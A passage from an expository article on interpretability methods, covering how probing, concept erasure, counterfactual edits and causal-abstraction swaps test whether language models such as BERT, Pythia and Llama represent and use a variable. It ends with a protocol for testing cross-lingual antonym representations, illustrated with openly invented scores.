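where m is the largest distance possible from the starting probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

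Suppose a researcher tries to change a state from French to English without changing the task. After the edit, the language probe gives English a probability of 90 percent, so completeness is 0.9. The task probe's probability for "antonym" falls from 80 to 60 percent, a distance of 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75 and reliability is 0.82. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness and reliability are close to zero.

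Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". Each method was meant to alter information about the subject's number (singular or plural) without affecting information about the number of the other noun, "keys". RLACE, like INLP, removes directions that linear classifiers could use. AlterRep uses INLP's directions to move the state to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries. The other three methods come from research on fooling classifiers, and make small changes throughout the state until a neural probe predicts the opposite value. The table gives scores for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

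| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

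The more reliable edits also tended to change BERT's answers more. Before editing, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time. At most settings, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. But AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, so a linear edit that works well near the output may work poorly in the middle layers.

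The low completeness scores for removal call for some caution. AlterRep scored 1.00 and INLP scored 0.33, although both used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suspect that the validation probes are partly responsible. Every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the probes were never trained on states like those that removal produces. If a probe answers "plural" with 90 percent confidence for every sentence after an erasure, its answers carry no information about the subject, but the formula gives a completeness of only 1 − 2 · 0.4, or 0.2.

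A new probe trained on the edited states avoids this problem and shows whether the information is still there. A probe trained on normal states is more like the model's later layers, whose weights are also fixed, so it makes sense to report both.

In May 2026, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, proposed a method that needs no probe to make the edit. To change a singular subject to a plural one, it raises the score of "are" and lowers the score of "is". In the last layer each step is simply

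h ← h + α(w_are − w_is)

where w_are and w_is are the rows of the output matrix for the two words, and α is the step size. Lowering "is" matters, because two words with similar rows tend to rise together. When the researchers only raised the score of the new word, completeness in Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 0.94 to 0.74.

On the same kind of agreement sentences, the method reached a reliability of 0.87 in that model and 0.89 in Pythia 70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. This is a good result for controlling a model, but weak evidence about what the model uses. The edit pushes the state directly towards "are", so it would change the verb whether or not the model had represented the subject's number. In the last layer, a probe for a plural subject may also be detecting little more than the predicted verb. Khorasani and colleagues evaluated the edits only with validation probes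 and worked in the last layer by default, so their scores don't show how well the method would work in the middle layers.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

In a stricter test, researchers first predict the effect of changing part of the network. They use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The algorithm has named variables, and it is correct only if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

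For the antonym prompt, the algorithm might be "work out the relation, then apply it to the query". The base could be an antonym prompt that ends in "clean", and the source a synonym prompt that ends in "big". If one part of the hidden state holds the relation, copying that part from source to base should make the model answer "pure". The original answer, "dirty", would mean the copied part had no effect, and "large" would mean it also contained the query.

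Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to find such a part. Earlier searches looked for groups of individual neurons, but a network can spread a variable over many neurons that also serve other purposes. The new method looks for a rotation R of the hidden state after which the variable occupies a few coordinates of its own. The swap is

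h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R·h_base + D·R·h_source]

where D keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts only R, to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's predictions. The share of swaps that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate why the rotation matters with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. The network mixes the inputs by rotating them 20 degrees, and answers "true" if the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (false, true) become (−0.34, 0.94), and (true, true) become (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first input of (false, true) with the first input of (true, true) should change the answer to "true". But copying the first rotated number gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network answers "false". Undoing the rotation, swapping the first input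 and rotating again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true", as predicted.

They then trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that both A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D count as "true". In the first layer, the best rotation for the variables "first pair equal" and "second pair equal" was 100 percent accurate on the training data. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60 percent.

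In another experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the two differ in a single word (such as "taxi" and "car"). Swapping the part of the hidden state that supposedly encoded "the first word implies the second" worked perfectly at layer 9. But the researchers then found a smaller part within it that carried the identity of a single word, with an accuracy of 97 to 98 percent, so the apparent relation was a pair of stored words. In the equality network, the same search did no better than chance. A part of a hidden state that appears to encode "antonym" needs the same search, because it may only contain the example words.

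### Maps that are too flexible

The theory does not require the map to be a rotation, and a model may encode some variables nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states, which they show is almost surely true of transformers at initialisation. The map can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the state, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and return a state that yields the required answer, so the map itself performs the computation that the experiment attributes to the network.

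Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including models that can't do the task. They tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Only the two largest models learn this task. With a nonlinear map, the swaps worked perfectly in untrained, randomly initialised models of every size, though they worked less well in the two small models after training. The largest model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but swaps with an eight-layer nonlinear map were nearly perfect at every stage of training. The success of swaps with linear maps matched the model's actual ability much more closely.

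The problem showed up on names that were not in the map's training data, where the swaps had low accuracy, as one would expect of a lookup table.

In a philosophical reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem. They agree that an unrestricted map is enough for a minimal notion of implementing an algorithm, since it gives someone control over the network, but they deny that every such match explains anything. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, and for this the map has to pick out parts that play a role in how the network itself works. For example, if a child has learned to compare relations between shapes and faces, the same account should still hold when arrows replace the faces. They therefore recommend restricting the map and testing it on new kinds of input.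 The right restriction may differ between systems and tasks, and they don't claim that linear maps are always the right choice.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that even linear maps can find variables a model doesn't use. For example, someone could add a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but connects to nothing later in the model. The model also has a direction that determines whether it outputs "is" or "are". A map can join the neuron to this direction, so that swapping in "the woman" changes the verb to "are". The swap works every time, although the model never uses gender to determine the verb.

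The researchers found a case of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1 percent of two-digit additions right. A plausible algorithm adds the units, adds the tens and carries a one if necessary. Swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find a carry variable in this model with a plain rotation, but they could with a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, and this worked on held-out problems. Yet removing those two dimensions at layer 20 lowered accuracy only to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent when random pairs of dimensions were removed. The drop of about 0.3 points is more than twice the variation among the random results (0.13), but it is far too small if the model relies on those dimensions to carry.

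Plotting the model's answers over the two dimensions gave a further check. When the variable was one that a model used, such as whether the subject was singular or plural, singular prompts already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produced plural verbs. For the false carry variable, prompts with either value lay in a neutral region, and the direction that separated the two groups was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

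### One protocol for the antonym task

A swap can succeed with a variable the model doesn't use, and an erasure can be harmless for many reasons. Because the two tests fail in different ways, using both can rule out more than either can alone.

Suppose a researcher writes equal numbers of multiple-choice antonym and synonym prompts in English and French. The options for "clean" are (a) late, (b) dirty, (c) pure and (d) empty, or their French equivalents. The answer is a letter, so the model doesn't have to select an output language. If the edit removes the task information but keeps the meaning of the query, the model should pick b or c and score about 50 percent. If the edit breaks the model completely, it should score about 25 percent.

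1. **Probe across languages.** At each layer, subtract each language's average state. Train a linear probe on English prompts to tell antonyms from synonyms at the last position, and test it on French prompts.
2. **Erase the language.** Do this at one layer at a time, with LEACE. Compare the result with the removal of the same number of random directions that carry as much variation. Record how far the right answer leads as well as the accuracy.
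3. **Check the erasure.** Train a new nonlinear probe for language on the edited states, both across all prompts and within each task. Train others on the states of later layers. If the language comes back there, erase it at every position from the chosen layer up.
4. **Remove the task part.** Take the difference between the average antonym and synonym states in English, and set every state's position along it to the midpoint between the tasks, from the chosen layer up. Do this for prompts in both languages. Repeat with random directions, and check that the model can still do something unrelated, such as addition.
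5. **Swap the task part.** Copy it between two English prompts, then from French prompts into English ones. As a control, copy it between prompts for the same task, which should change nothing.
6. **Change the prompts.** Keep every direction fixed, and repeat the removal and the swap with open-ended prompts, with instructions such as "Give the opposite of", and with rarer words.

The swap should not bring the source's language along. If P projects onto the task direction, and μ_base and μ_source are the average states for the two languages, the edit is

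h′ = h_base + P[(h_source − μ_source) − (h_base − μ_base)]

In the additive example, where French states differed from English ones by (−4, −2), the base was English antonym at (7, 6) and the source was French synonym at (−1, 4). The averages were (5, 6) for English and (1, 4) for French. Along the first number, the source is 2 below its language's average and the base is 2 above its own, so the edit subtracts 4 from the base and gives (3, 6), which is the English synonym state. Copying the first number directly would give (−1, 6), which the model never produces.

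The table shows invented scores, in percent, for four imaginary models tested with the protocol. Each model gets 95 percent right before any edit, and removing random directions does not change that figure. For swaps, the score is the share of answers that change to the other task's answer.

| Invented test result | Abstract and used | Abstract but unused | Redundant surface code | Failed erasure |
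| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English task probe, tested on French | 94 | 93 | 5 | 6 |
| Accuracy, language erased at one layer | 94 | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| New language probe, same layer | 51 | 50 | 52 | 97 |
| New language probe, later layer | 88 | 87 | 90 | 97 |
| Accuracy, language erased from that layer up | 92 | 93 | 51 | 94 |
| Accuracy, task part removed | 52 | 94 | 51 | 50 |
| Swap within English | 91 | 3 | 92 | 91 |
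| Swap from French into English | 88 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Erasing the language at one layer is harmless in all four models, so we would learn almost nothing from that test alone. In every model, a new probe can still detect the language in a later layer.

In the model whose task information is **abstract and used**, the probe transfers, and the model can still do the task after the language information is removed, even when that information can't be restored. Removing the task part reduces the model to chance when choosing between antonym and synonym. A task part taken from French works in English.

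A probe can decode the task just as well from the **abstract but unused** encoding. But removing or swapping that encoding doesn't change the model's behavior, so the model must be getting the task from somewhere else. Whether that other source is abstract remains open.

In the **redundant surface code** model, the direction that means "antonym" in English means "synonym" in French, so the English probe is nearly always wrong on French prompts. Later layers interpret the direction correctly as long as they can recover the language from another copy of that information. Once the researcher erases every copy, accuracy drops to 51 percent. Removing the task part hurts this model as much as the abstract one, so the damage shows that the model uses the direction but not that the languages share it. The swap from French determines whether they do.

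The **failed erasure** column describes a similar model, but the eraser leaves a nonlinear trace of the language. Accuracy stays at 94 percent even with erasure at every layer. Without the new probe's score of 97, this would look like excellent evidence for abstraction. The probe and the swap across languages don't depend on the eraser, and both show that the model isn't abstract.

Real results will be less clear-cut. Part of a model's task direction could be shared between languages while the rest is separate, which would give intermediate scores in several rows. The size of the effects would then matter more than which column they resemble.

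### What the protocol can't exclude

A false task variable could still pass this test. Removing the false carry variable did almost no harm, but another false variable might combine a task signal that the model doesn't use with a direction that it does use for its answers. Removing that variable would do damage, and swapping it would work. The protocol makes this less likely by taking the task direction from average states instead of training it to change the answers. One can also check whether unedited prompts already lie in the region that produces their own answers, but neither precaution rules out a false variable.

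Self-repair can cause the opposite error by making a model that normally relies on the task part look like the "abstract but unused" case. Freezing the compensating components helps only if the researcher has found them all.

The direction may also represent something narrower than "antonym". For pairs like clean and dirty or happy and sad, reversing the sentiment gives the same answers. Pairs such as north and south would distinguish the two, but experimenters can only test the alternatives they think of. Similarly, researchers found the stored words in BERT only because they looked for them.

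Language information may remain even if a new probe can't find it, since a stronger probe might. Each set of scores applies only to one layer and one position. For example, a model could pass every test at layer 15 but fail the swap across languages at layer 28, where it has already begun to turn the task into a particular word.
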